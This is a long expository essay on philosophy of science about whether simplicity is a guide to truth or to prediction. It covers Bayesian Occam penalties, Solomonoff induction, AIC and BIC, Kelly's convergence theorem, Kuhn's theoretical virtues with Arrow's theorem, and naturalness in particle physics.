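Karl Popper pointed out in 1959 that treating simpler laws as more probable contradicts the rules of probability. The general formula for a parabola is y = a + bx + cx², which becomes the formula for a straight line when c is zero. If the true law is a line, it therefore also belongs to the parabola family, so the parabola family must be at least as probable. Popper preferred to start with the line because it rules out more observations and is therefore easier to refute, and he thought this made it *less* probable.

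The standard fix is to exclude c = 0 from the parabola family. The two hypotheses are then "c is exactly zero" and "c is some other number". Neither contains the other, so we can give the line a prior of 2/3 and the parabola 1/3 without contradiction.

The repair makes Jeffreys's rule consistent, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. If we spread our probability smoothly over all the values c might have, the probability that c is exactly zero is zero. To favour the line, we have to put a lump of probability on that one value, which probability theory allows but does not require. We sometimes have good grounds for doing so, for instance when a well-supported theory implies that a quantity is exactly zero. Without such grounds, the lump only expresses the preference for simplicity mathematically. Jeffreys did not know whether anyone would state the postulate precisely enough to give every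 law an exact prior.

### The penalty for free parameters

Bayesians have another argument that does not require any bias towards simple hypotheses in the priors. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. One hypothesis is that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5. A more flexible hypothesis is that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. For any value of p, the probability of getting 60 heads is

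P(60 heads | p) = C(100, 60) × p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰

where C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose which 60 tosses land heads. This gives 0.0108 for p = 0.5. The best-fitting value is p = 0.6, which gives 0.0812, so the flexible hypothesis seems to be ahead by more than 7 to 1.

But before the tosses, the flexible hypothesis also allowed values of p far from 0.6, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make 60 heads almost impossible. Its likelihood is the average of the likelihoods for all the values of p it allows, weighted by their prior probabilities. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, this average is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The result therefore slightly favours a fixed chance of 0.5, by about 1.1 to 1.

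One can derive 1/101 without calculus. Pick 101 random numbers between 0 and 1. Let the first be p, and count each of the others as heads if it is smaller than p and tails if it is larger. The number of heads depends only on p's rank among the 101 numbers. All 101 ranks are equally likely, so every number of heads from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101.

For a hypothesis with one free parameter and an even prior, the likelihood is roughly

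best-fitting likelihood × (range of values that fit well ÷ range of values allowed)

In this case the values that fit well cover about 0.12 of a total range of 1, and 0.0812 × 0.12 is again about 0.01. The factor of 0.12 is the penalty for the parameter. The physicist David MacKay emphasised that this penalty follows from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In a reply reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he agreed that anyone who favours simpler models "for some arbitrary reason is deluded and dangerous", but insisted that honest modelling embodies Occam's razor anyway.

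The size of the penalty depends on the prior over the parameter. If we knew the coin was at most slightly bent, we might spread p evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 instead. The average then rises to about 0.025, and the same 60 heads favour the flexible hypothesis by 2.3 to 1. Strong enough evidence also overcomes the penalty. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses and p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the flexible hypothesis is favoured by more than 20 million to 1.

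In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) applied this reasoning to Mercury's orbit. They took their figures from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who argued against relativity. Poor gave the unexplained motion as 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0, and reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9. The rival explanations, such as Seeliger's cloud and Hall's altered law of gravity, all contained a quantity that astronomers could adjust. Jefferys and Berger grouped them as a "fudged Newtonian" theory.

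Jefferys and Berger then had to decide what someone who held the rival theory should have expected before seeing the data. Newton's theory was well established, so small departures from it seemed more likely than large ones, and the motion could have been forwards or backwards. A departure as large as 100 seconds would also have disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. They therefore used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 seconds. The probability density at 41.6 is 0.16 for Einstein's theory and 0.0056 for its rival, so the observation favours Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1. Both theories are consistent with the observation, but the rival spread its probability over many values that astronomers did not observe.

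The choice of 50 seconds looks arbitrary, so they tried every other width. The ratio never fell below 27.76, because a narrower curve makes 41.6 seconds an extreme value and a wider one spreads the probability more thinly. They also proved that the odds are at least 15 to 1 for any curve that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides. The result is unusually robust, but it still depends on those two conditions. Someone who was sure that the motion would be forwards, and who spread the probability evenly from 0 to 50 seconds, would favour Einstein by only about 8 to 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 seconds would give odds of about 2,000 to 1. The vaguer the prior, the worse the flexible theory does, so its opponents can always make it look bad by giving it a vague prior.

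This argument is the strongest reason to connect simplicity with truth, but it only counts against parameters that affect what a theory predicts, because those are the ones that can let it fit almost any data. The solar system's velocity through Newton's absolute space is also a free parameter, but no observation depends on it, so it doesn't count against the theory. The same is true of an undetectable ether.

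A hypothesis can also be very complicated without having any free parameters. One example is the hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly the observed sequence of 100 heads and tails. Only a low prior counts against it, as with the hypothesis that the world began in 4004 BC complete with its fossils. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rigging hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, and if we treat them alike, each gets a tiny share of the probability we give to rigging. It is harder to say how to divide the prior probability among hypotheses in general.

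### Measuring complexity in bits

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published an answer that covers every pattern a computer can generate. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, and consider all the programs that could print it. If we produced a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting one particular program of length l would be 2^(−l). Solomonoff's prior for some data x is the chance that a program produced in this way prints a string that begins with x:

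M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count most. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this follows Epicurus as well as Ockham. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and under this rule a program that fits keeps some weight however long it is.

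A long program can overcome its disadvantage if it predicts well. Suppose the program for a coin that repeats heads, tails, tails forever is 30 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. The repeating coin then starts with odds of 1 to 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A fair coin gives each result a chance of one half, so every toss that follows the pattern doubles the repeating coin's odds. After 30 such tosses the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after 100 the odds favor the repeating coin by 2⁷⁰ to 1.

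The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently discovered a theorem that limits how much the language matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, someone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B. If the interpreter is c bits long, putting it in front of a program in B produces a program in A that is c bits longer. The shortest description of any data in A is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest in B, and c is the same for all data. For this reason, many people regard the length of the shortest program as an objective measure of simplicity.

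However, the constant can be as large as you like. If it is 1,000 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for any particular string, the difference between two languages can be "literally anything". For example, someone could design a language in which one short command generates all of Lorentz's theory, including the ether, while special relativity has to be spelled out in full.

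A bad choice of language does limited harm when hypotheses predict different data, because enough evidence will outweigh any constant. If they predict the same data, evidence cannot change the initial odds between them, which depend on the choice of language, so the theorem helps least with hypotheses that nobody can test directly. Solomonoff spent a long time looking for one objectively best machine, but in later writings he accepted that the choice is subjective and expresses what a person already believes.

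Solomonoff's prediction method favours simple patterns, and he proved in 1978 that it eventually predicts well whenever a computer can simulate the process that generates the data. Some writers have argued from this that Occam's razor leads to the truth, but Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, shows why the argument fails. By a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly those a Bayesian can get by giving computable, positive prior weights to all the processes that a computer can approximate. Any Bayesian predictor will converge on the truth if it gives the true process some positive weight. Solomonoff's method is therefore reliable because it leaves out no computable process, and a method that initially favoured a few very cumbersome programs would be reliable as well.

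The weights do affect how quickly the method learns. If the true process has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the total expected error is at most 20 bits, and if the weight is 2^(−1000), the limit is 1,000 bits. Favouring short programs therefore guarantees fast learning if the true process has a short program, but the argument was supposed to establish that it does.

Another difficulty is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program, we can construct a string by always choosing a next bit that the program gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this string, so it follows a computable pattern, but the program will never learn to predict it. Therefore, no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

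People can approximate Solomonoff prediction, for instance by limiting the number of steps each program may take. But Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these approximations do not always converge with one another as the data accumulate, even though the ideal versions do. Someone who appeals to convergence to answer the problem of language therefore cannot appeal to approximations to answer the problem of computability.

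### Counting worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies these ideas to quantum mechanics in the essay *Decoherence is Simple*. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Critics often object that this multiplies entities enormously. Yudkowsky replies that when we apply Occam's razor, we should count the bits in a program, not the objects it generates or the memory it uses. Atomic theory, for example, does not need a separate law for each atom in a gram of hydrogen.

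Yudkowsky adds that judging simplicity by counting objects has misled people before. Some once invoked Occam's razor against the suggestion that faint patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because it implied so many more stars. Counting objects would also commit us to thinking that a spaceship ceases to exist once the expansion of the universe has carried it beyond the reach of any signal. A program describing such a universe would need an extra law that makes things vanish at that distance. Yudkowsky thinks an interpretation with only one outcome must similarly add to the laws of quantum mechanics, so many-worlds is the simpler theory.

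This is a convincing reply to people who object to the number of worlds, but a much less convincing proof that many-worlds has the shorter program. Solomonoff's programs have to print the data that an observer has recorded, and a simulation of every branch needs further instructions to pick out one observer's record. After 100 measurements with two equally likely outcomes each, these instructions take about 100 bits. An interpretation with a single random outcome also needs about 100 bits to specify which results occurred, so the two may cancel out. The comparison would then be between the code that the single-outcome interpretation needs to remove the other branches and the code that many-worlds needs to find an observer among the branches with the right probabilities.

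Nobody has written either program, so nobody knows which is shorter. If the difference is a few hundred bits, using another programming language could change which one is shorter.

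## Simplicity as an aid to prediction

Even if nobody can show that simple theories are more likely to be true, scientists may still have reason to use them because they often predict better. In an example from Norton, a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it repeats those three times in a cycle fits the record perfectly, while the hypothesis that it comes at about 12:00 is slightly off each time. Norton points out that we would still prefer the second hypothesis. Anyone who believes in the cycle is making the mistake statisticians call overfitting, which is to treat accidents, such as heavy traffic on the second day, as part of the pattern.

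### How much a good fit overstates accuracy

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large the effect is on average. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought his result to philosophers' attention in 1994, because it gave scientists a reason to care about simplicity without assuming that nature is simple. The result concerns models, which are families of hypotheses that differ only in the values of their free parameters. "The coin has some fixed chance of heads" is a model with one free parameter. To predict anything with it, we have to choose a value, usually the one that makes the old data most probable. A model's predictive accuracy is how well it does on average when we fit it to one set of data and then use it to predict another.

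Suppose a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, so the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.55. Statisticians measure fit by ln L, the natural logarithm of the likelihood, and higher values mean a better fit. For these tosses, ln L is −68.8 if the chance is 0.55 and −69.3 if it is 0.5, so the fitted value scores 0.5 higher than the true one. But another 100 tosses will produce 50 heads on average, and the fitted value will then score −69.8 on average, which is 0.5 lower than the true value's −69.3. The fitted value therefore scores 1 point better on the tosses used to fit it than it will, on average, on new ones.

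With 50 heads there would have been no overstatement, and with 60 it would have been about 4 points. Akaike proved that, over all the samples we might have drawn, it averages about 1 point for each free parameter. So if k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the best-fitting hypothesis in the model, a fairer estimate of its accuracy on new data is

ln L − k

The proof relies on several assumptions, and Sober (2002) sets out three of them in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*. The first is a choice to measure a hypothesis's distance from the truth by how far its score falls short, on average, of the true hypothesis's score. The second is that the new data come from the same source as the old and sample it in the same way. The third is that repeated estimates of each parameter would follow a bell curve, which normally requires plenty of data. Norton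 adds that some hypothesis in the model must be exactly true. This is awkward when rival models share no hypotheses, because at most one of them can meet the condition.

Sober welcomes the fact that some of these assumptions are empirical, because we can then use evidence to decide when to prefer simplicity. But it also limits where we can rely on the result. Someone who fits a model to nearby galaxies and applies it to a region from which no signal can arrive has to assume that the region resembles ours, which nobody can check.

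### Two scores that disagree

Statisticians usually multiply Akaike's estimate by −2, so that lower scores are better. The result is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Its best-known competitor is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. With n observations, the formulas are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

For 100 observations, ln n is about 4.6, so BIC adds a penalty of about 4.6 for each free parameter, while AIC adds 2. The scores for the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses are as follows.

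| Hypothesis | k | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads fixed at 0.5 | 0 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| Adjustable chance of heads | 1 | 5.02 | 7.02 | 9.63 |

With 60 heads in 100 tosses, a model that fits the chance of heads to the data has a better AIC score than one that fixes the chance at one half, by about 2.0. The fixed model has the better BIC score, by about 0.6. In 100 tosses, the fixed model has the better AIC score for 43 to 57 heads and the better BIC score for 40 to 60.

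According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no real conflict between AIC and BIC because the two criteria have different aims. AIC estimates how well a model will predict, while BIC is meant to find the model that is most probably true. BIC approximates the Bayesian comparison of average likelihoods. It amounts to dividing the best-fitting likelihood by the square root of n for each free parameter, which turns 0.0812 into 0.0081 and favours the fixed chance by 1.3 to 1. The exact calculation gave 1.1 to 1. Many statisticians think the conflict is real and want to find out which criterion does best in the widest range of situations. Thomas Kuhn thought the weight given to simplicity was a matter of taste.

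The explanation in terms of aims seems right, because the difference between them is clear in large samples. If we toss a fair coin a million times, AIC still has about a 16 percent chance of selecting the adjustable model. This hardly matters for prediction, since the fitted chance will be extremely close to 0.5. But for someone who wants to know whether the chance is exactly 0.5, it is an error, and more data will not make it less likely, whereas BIC's chance of making the same error shrinks towards zero. The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) similarly complains in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that people who use AIC may never settle on the true theory.

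It is also easy to get a misleadingly good AIC score. Norton describes a trick that, applied to the coin, produces the hypothesis that the chance of heads is exactly 0.6. This hypothesis has no free parameters and fits the data as well as any fixed chance can, so its AIC is 5.02, which is better than both of the others. Akaike's theorem does not justify that score, because somebody chose 0.6 after seeing the data. The formula adjusts only for the number of free parameters, so whoever uses it has to know where the hypothesis came from.

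### Why better predictions need not mean truth

A false model can predict better than a true one. In Sober's example, a scientist measures samples from two large populations of corn plants and finds average heights of 62 and 64 inches. In one model, the populations can have different averages, while in the other the averages are exactly equal, which is almost certainly false. Fitted to the data, the first model gives 62 and 64 inches, and the second gives 63 inches for both.

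Suppose the scientist measured ten plants from each population, that heights within a population have a standard deviation of 5 inches, and that the true averages differ by 1 inch. If we estimate each population's average from its own sample, the average squared error will be 2.5. If we pool the samples and use one estimate for both populations, it will be 1.5, because twice as many plants go into the estimate. With a thousand plants from each population, separate estimates would be much better. The model with a single average is therefore more accurate when data are scarce, even though the scientist knew it was false.

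Kelly concludes that overfitting has nothing to do with finding the true theory. Even if we knew the true theory, we might make better predictions with an oversimplified one if we had to estimate the true theory's parameters from a small sample. Norton disagrees about Akaike's criterion, arguing that it is designed to find the truth because no hypothesis can have a better average score than the true one. Kelly is talking about theories whose parameters must still be estimated, whereas Norton's argument applies to a hypothesis with the true values already filled in. Such a hypothesis will predict best, but we never start with one. Sober allows for both points, since he thinks we should judge models by how well they predict and fitted hypotheses by how close they are to the truth.

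This defence of simplicity gives no reason to prefer one of two theories that make the same predictions, because both are equally accurate. Sober (1996) discussed this case in *Parsimony and predictive equivalence*. AIC's penalty does not separate the theories either, because it corrects for overfitting, and nobody can overfit a parameter that makes no difference to any prediction, such as absolute velocity.

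### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly (2007) defends simplicity differently, arguing in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* that it helps us reach the true theory without unnecessary changes of position. For example, a physicist who assumes that a particle does not exist, and drops that assumption only if someone detects it, changes position at most once. The paper turns this idea into a general theorem.

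A scientist might want to know how one quantity depends on another and be able to measure both with increasing precision. If the graph is a horizontal line, no measurement will ever rule that out. If it slopes or curves very slightly, the measurements will eventually reveal this, though perhaps not for centuries. Kelly calls such discoveries effects. An effect appears only if it exists, but it may take arbitrarily long to appear. The simplest theory is the one that includes only the effects found so far.

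Suppose Anna says the line is horizontal until a slope appears, while Ben says it slopes but switches to saying it is horizontal if no slope has appeared after a certain time. Anna, like the physicist, changes her mind at most once, but Ben changes his twice if a slope appears after he has switched. If the line is horizontal, Ben changes his mind once and Anna never changes hers.

No method can guarantee a limit on its changes of mind, because more effects may always appear. Kelly therefore compares worst cases separately for worlds with no further effects, with one, with two, and so on. He considers only methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, and judges them by their false answers, their changes of mind and how late those changes come. According to his theorem, the best methods in every group of worlds are those that never choose any theory but the simplest one that fits, and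 keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. Scientists who break this rule make their worst case worse in every group. Those who have already broken it will still do best by following it from now on.

As Kelly acknowledges, Anna has an advantage only in the worst case. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the line is horizontal, a 70 percent chance that a slope will appear before Ben gives up, and a 10 percent chance that one will appear later. Anna can then expect 0.8 changes of mind (0.7 + 0.1), while Ben can expect 0.4 (0.2 + 2 × 0.1). To be sure of changing her mind less often on average than people like Ben, however long they hold out, Anna would need the horizontal line to have a prior probability of at least one half, which a defence of simplicity cannot take for granted.

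Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that the theorem gives us no reason for confidence in the theory we hold now. Passengers trust their lives to the accepted theory of flight. A more complicated theory could fit everything observed so far, yet imply that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. By Kelly's argument, engineers should keep the accepted theory because this limits how often they change their minds in the long run, but the argument gives them no reason to think that tomorrow's flights will be safe.

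Kelly could reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so nobody else can supply such a reason either. Fitzpatrick grants that there is no fully adequate theory of inductive support, but thinks people rely on scientific predictions so heavily that an account of science has to justify at least some confidence in them. This objection is strong if Kelly's theorem is meant as a guide to what to believe. It is weaker if the theorem is meant as a guide to which theory to work on first, since a scientist making that choice may care a great deal about avoiding detours.

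The theorem does not apply to empirically equivalent theories, because no method is guaranteed to find the true one among them. Fitzpatrick reports that Kelly accepts this and thinks Occam's razor can lead us only to an empirically adequate theory in such cases.

### Facts about a particular subject

Sober holds that the force of parsimony depends on facts about the particular subject, a view he calls local. Norton agrees and calls simplicity a surrogate for such facts. Sober's *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor* (1990) supports this view with two examples from biology.

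When wolves attack musk oxen, the adult males form a circle around the females and young. Some biologists thought this behaviour evolved because groups that did it outlasted groups that did not. In 1966 George C. Williams proposed that each animal was doing what was best for itself, since a large ox is safer standing its ground against wolves and a small one is safer running away. Williams preferred this explanation because it was simpler.

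Sober asks why the more parsimonious explanation should be more likely to be true, and finds the answer in population biology. Within any group, selfish animals leave more offspring than those that make sacrifices for others. Self-sacrifice can therefore spread only if groups differ enough and the more cooperative ones start new groups before selfishness takes over. Williams thought these conditions were rare in nature, and if so, explanations based on competition between groups deserve a low prior probability. But that reason no longer applies to a species once biologists find that it meets the conditions, and David Sloan Wilson and others have argued that many insects do. Competition between groups then becomes a serious candidate explanation, even though it is no more parsimonious than before.

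Sober's other example concerns family trees of species. Pigeons and sparrows have wings and iguanas do not. If the common ancestor of all three had no wings, a tree that pairs pigeons with sparrows requires only one change, the evolution of wings, while a tree that pairs sparrows with iguanas requires at least two. Many biologists prefer the tree with fewer changes.

Whether they are right to do so depends on how often such traits change. Suppose a trait has a 10 percent chance of changing, in either direction, along each branch of the tree. The probability of what we observe is then 0.081 if pigeons and sparrows are the closer relatives and 0.009 if sparrows and iguanas are, so the observation favours the more parsimonious tree by 9 to 1. If the chance of a change is 50 percent, both probabilities are 0.125 and the observation is no evidence either way. Sober also describes a case in which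 changes are much more likely on some branches than on others, and the observation favours the less parsimonious tree. The number of changes each tree requires is the same in all three cases, but the value of that number as evidence differs.

These examples make a good case for the local view, but it is hard to extend to everything. Biologists learn how often traits change by generalising from the species they have studied, and infinitely many generalisations fit those species equally well. Kelly thinks only a preference for simplicity can narrow them down to one. Defenders of the local view can answer that other facts support the generalisation, and further facts support those. Scientists do argue this way, but that doesn't explain how anyone could have made the first generalisation.

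If the local view is correct, simplicity is not evidence for a hypothesis when nobody knows the relevant facts. Sober points out that ignorance alone cannot give one hypothesis a higher prior probability than another. Biologists can study other populations to find out how often the conditions for group selection occur. Physicists cannot examine other universes to find out how often they contain an undetectable ether, so they can use only the agnostic version of Occam's razor.

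## Elegance, naturalness and the weighing of virtues

Simplicity is only one of the things scientists look for in a theory, and a theory that does well in one respect often does badly in another. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five criteria. A theory should be accurate, with consequences that agree with observation; consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories; broad in scope, explaining more than the facts it was designed for; simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected; and fruitful, leading scientists to new findings.

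These criteria conflicted when astronomers had to choose between Ptolemy's earth-centred system and Copernicus's sun-centred one. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's was simpler, but only in one sense. It needed one circle per planet to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating a planet's exact position, which was what astronomers spent their time on, took about as much labour in either system.

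Even accuracy can favour each of two rival theories on different points. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which phlogiston theorists had hardly tried to do, but it could not explain why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from, as the phlogiston theory did.

Kuhn concluded that two scientists who accept the same criteria and know the same facts can rationally choose different theories, because they may weigh the criteria differently. The weights matter most when theories are empirically equivalent, since scientists then cannot use accuracy to choose between them and must rely on the other criteria.

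### Combining several rankings

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that there may be none. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst, and the choice of theory as an election. Suppose three criteria rank theories A, B and C as follows.

| | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
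|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

If we compare theories two at a time and prefer the one that does better on most criteria, we may find that each theory loses to another and none is best. This happens with three theories if A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope.

Majority voting is only one possible rule, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about all rules that turn individual rankings into an overall ranking. Applied to theories, it says that no rule can meet these four conditions when there are three or more theories to choose from:

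- The rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- A theory that does better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- No criterion is so dominant that doing better on it always guarantees a higher overall rank.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose we rank theories A, B and C on all five of Kuhn's criteria and give a theory two points for each first place and one for each second. On three criteria the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If nobody had thought of C, the same points would give A 8 and B 7, so A would win. C is worse than B on every criterion, yet considering it changes which of the other two we prefer.

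Okasha considers several ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The theorem does not apply when there are only two theories, as in all of Kuhn's examples, but scientists often face more. If two quantities are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. One could also let accuracy decide and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain errors, so always preferring the closest fit leads to overfitting. This rule is also little help with empirically equivalent theories, because they tie on accuracy and we would still have to decide which criterion comes next.

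Okasha thinks the best way out is to use more information than a ranking, which shows which of two theories is simpler but not by how much. The economist Amartya Sen showed that acceptable rules for combining people's preferences exist if we can compare how much different people gain or lose. For theories, we would need to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. Bayesians do this when they multiply a prior by a likelihood, and so do statisticians who use Akaike's formula, which subtracts one point of log-likelihood for each free parameter. But this makes many rules possible, which brings back Kuhn's problem. It is also hard to see how anyone could say how much scope is worth a given amount of fruitfulness.

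In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes grading theories on each virtue. An astronomer around 1600 might have given Ptolemy's system Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's system Good, Bad and Very Good on the same virtues. Each theory's overall grade is its middle one, which is Good for both. The proposed tie-break favours the theory whose grades are closer together, so Ptolemy's system wins, although Copernicus's wins if the astronomer counts simplicity twice.

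The proposal avoids Arrow's result, but it assumes that a grade of Good means the same for simplicity as for consistency, which is the kind of comparison that seemed difficult in the first place. It is also unclear why a theory with more even grades should be more likely to be true. The example supports Kuhn, since the winner depends on a weight the astronomer has to choose.

### When every serious rival has virtues

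Samuel Schindler argued in 2018 that a theory that meets all five of Kuhn's criteria is likely to be true. Tulodziecki replies that even if this is right, it would settle few real disputes. Scientific controversies are serious because each side has a credible theory with at least some virtues. One rival may explain more and make more new predictions, while another is simpler and suggests more research. Counting virtues does not help, because a theory with fewer virtues may have the important ones to a much higher degree.

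Mohammadian's account in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* (2025) also faces this difficulty. On that account, the aim of theorizing is to produce theories with as many virtues as possible, to the highest possible degree. That aim does not settle which theory to prefer when one has more virtues and another has them to a higher degree.

Tulodziecki's own view is that a theory's virtue counts only if it helps scientists achieve something they are trying to achieve at the time. In Kuhn's example, which fits this view well, the smaller number of circles in Copernicus's system was of little use to astronomers who wanted to compute positions, but it mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo. On this view, only historical research into a particular dispute can show whether a virtue counted in it.

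This explains why scientists can have good reasons for a choice even though no general ranking of virtues exists. But Tulodziecki grants that a virtue can serve the goals of science without making a theory more likely to be true. Someone who wants to know whether a hidden thing exists therefore needs a further argument that theories with that virtue tend to be true in the case at hand.

### Beauty

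Some physicists have thought that a theory's beauty is a reason to believe it. *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) traces this idea from Kepler to the present. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, held that the beauty of a theory's equations is a better guide to truth than its agreement with the data, since a disagreement may turn out to be temporary. Steven Weinberg, who helped to unify two of the fundamental forces, thought that past successes had trained physicists' taste. For Weinberg, a beautiful theory was a rigid one, in which changing any part would ruin the whole.

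The philosopher James McAllister developed a general account of this training in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). When theories with a certain feature succeed, scientists come to find that feature beautiful and look for it in new theories. If this is right, their taste reflects what has worked so far, and it can mislead them when they turn to a new subject. Kepler's contemporaries, for instance, were used to circles and found his elliptical orbits ugly. Erraticus' *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* (2018) adds that James Clerk Maxwell disliked his own theory of electric and magnetic fields, because physicists of the time admired mechanisms with gears and bolts.

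McAllister's account also makes it difficult to check whether beauty is a reliable sign. Suppose physicists today call 8 in 10 successful theories beautiful. To judge how strong this evidence is, we also need to know how many failed theories they would have called beautiful. If the figure is 6 in 10, beauty multiplies a theory's odds of success by only 4/3, which raises a probability of 0.1 to about 0.13. Even this overstates the strength of the evidence if physicists find theories beautiful partly because they succeeded. A fair test would use judgements physicists made before they knew how the theories would fare.

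The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a taste for beauty had misled her field. Erraticus makes the same case with a list of beautiful ideas that turned out to be wrong. Kepler thought the spacing of the planets matched five regular solids nested inside one another, and later physicists proposed that atoms are knots in the ether and that the universe has always looked much as it does now. These examples show that beautiful ideas can be wrong, but not how often they are, because critics can choose failures as easily as Dirac could choose successes.

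According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the editors of a 2001 book on simplicity surveyed 25 economists who had recently won the Nobel prize. Nearly all said that they took simplicity into account in their own research and considered it a good quality in an economic theory. Riesch interviewed 40 scientists for a study published in 2010 and found that they held a range of views about what simplicity is and what it is for. Both studies recorded attitudes, and neither tested whether simpler theories turned out to be right. The laureates are also an unusual group, since economists whose simple theories failed may have valued simplicity just as highly but did not win the prize.

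### Naturalness and the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists have made Weinberg's idea of rigidity more exact. They call a theory natural if its parameters don't need very fine adjustment to give the values we observe. Naturalness is a good test case because physicists used it to predict what a machine would find.

The prediction concerned the Higgs boson, a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, the square of this mass is the sum of a basic term and a correction due to other particles. The square of 125 is about 15,600. If the correction is 1,000,000, the basic term must be about −984,400, and the two cancel to within 1.6 percent. Increasing the correction by 1 percent would then increase the total by 64 percent. If the Standard Model holds all the way up to the energies where the quantum effects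 of gravity become strong, the correction is around 10³⁸ and the two terms have to cancel to more than thirty digits.

Most physicists did not believe in such a coincidence and looked for something that would keep the correction small. The most popular candidate was supersymmetry, in which every known kind of particle has a partner whose contribution cancels its own. The cancellation is less complete if the partners are heavier. To avoid fine adjustment, the partners could not be much heavier than the Higgs boson, so the Large Hadron Collider should have been able to produce them.

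Physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012 but have found no partner particles. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026), a history of theories beyond the Standard Model, describes the simplest natural solutions as unconfirmed and severely constrained. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), every known solution that relies on new particles near the Higgs boson's mass now needs an adjustment generally finer than one part in a hundred.

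It is less clear what this refutes. Suppose a physicist gave supersymmetry a probability of 0.5 and thought that, if it was true, experiments had an 80 percent chance of finding superpartners by now. The failure to find any lowers the probability to about 0.17. But the 80 percent came from naturalness. A physicist who never expected natural values, and put the chance at 10 percent, would end at 0.47. Naturalness was an auxiliary assumption, so physicists can give it up and keep supersymmetry. Wells (2026), in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics*, observes that average confidence in supersymmetry has fallen, although many researchers are as confident as before.

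In defense of naturalness, *The Super-Composite Higgs* points out that supersymmetry could still explain most of the gap between the Higgs boson's mass and the scale of gravity, even if it leaves a smaller gap unexplained. An adjustment of one part in several hundred is less troubling than one of thirty digits. But supersymmetry had this advantage before the collider was switched on, so the advantage is not new evidence that the partners exist. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) credits naturalness with past discoveries but concedes that it may not keep working at higher energies. Many known quantities are natural, but physicists used naturalness to predict only a few of them and noticed afterwards that the rest were natural.

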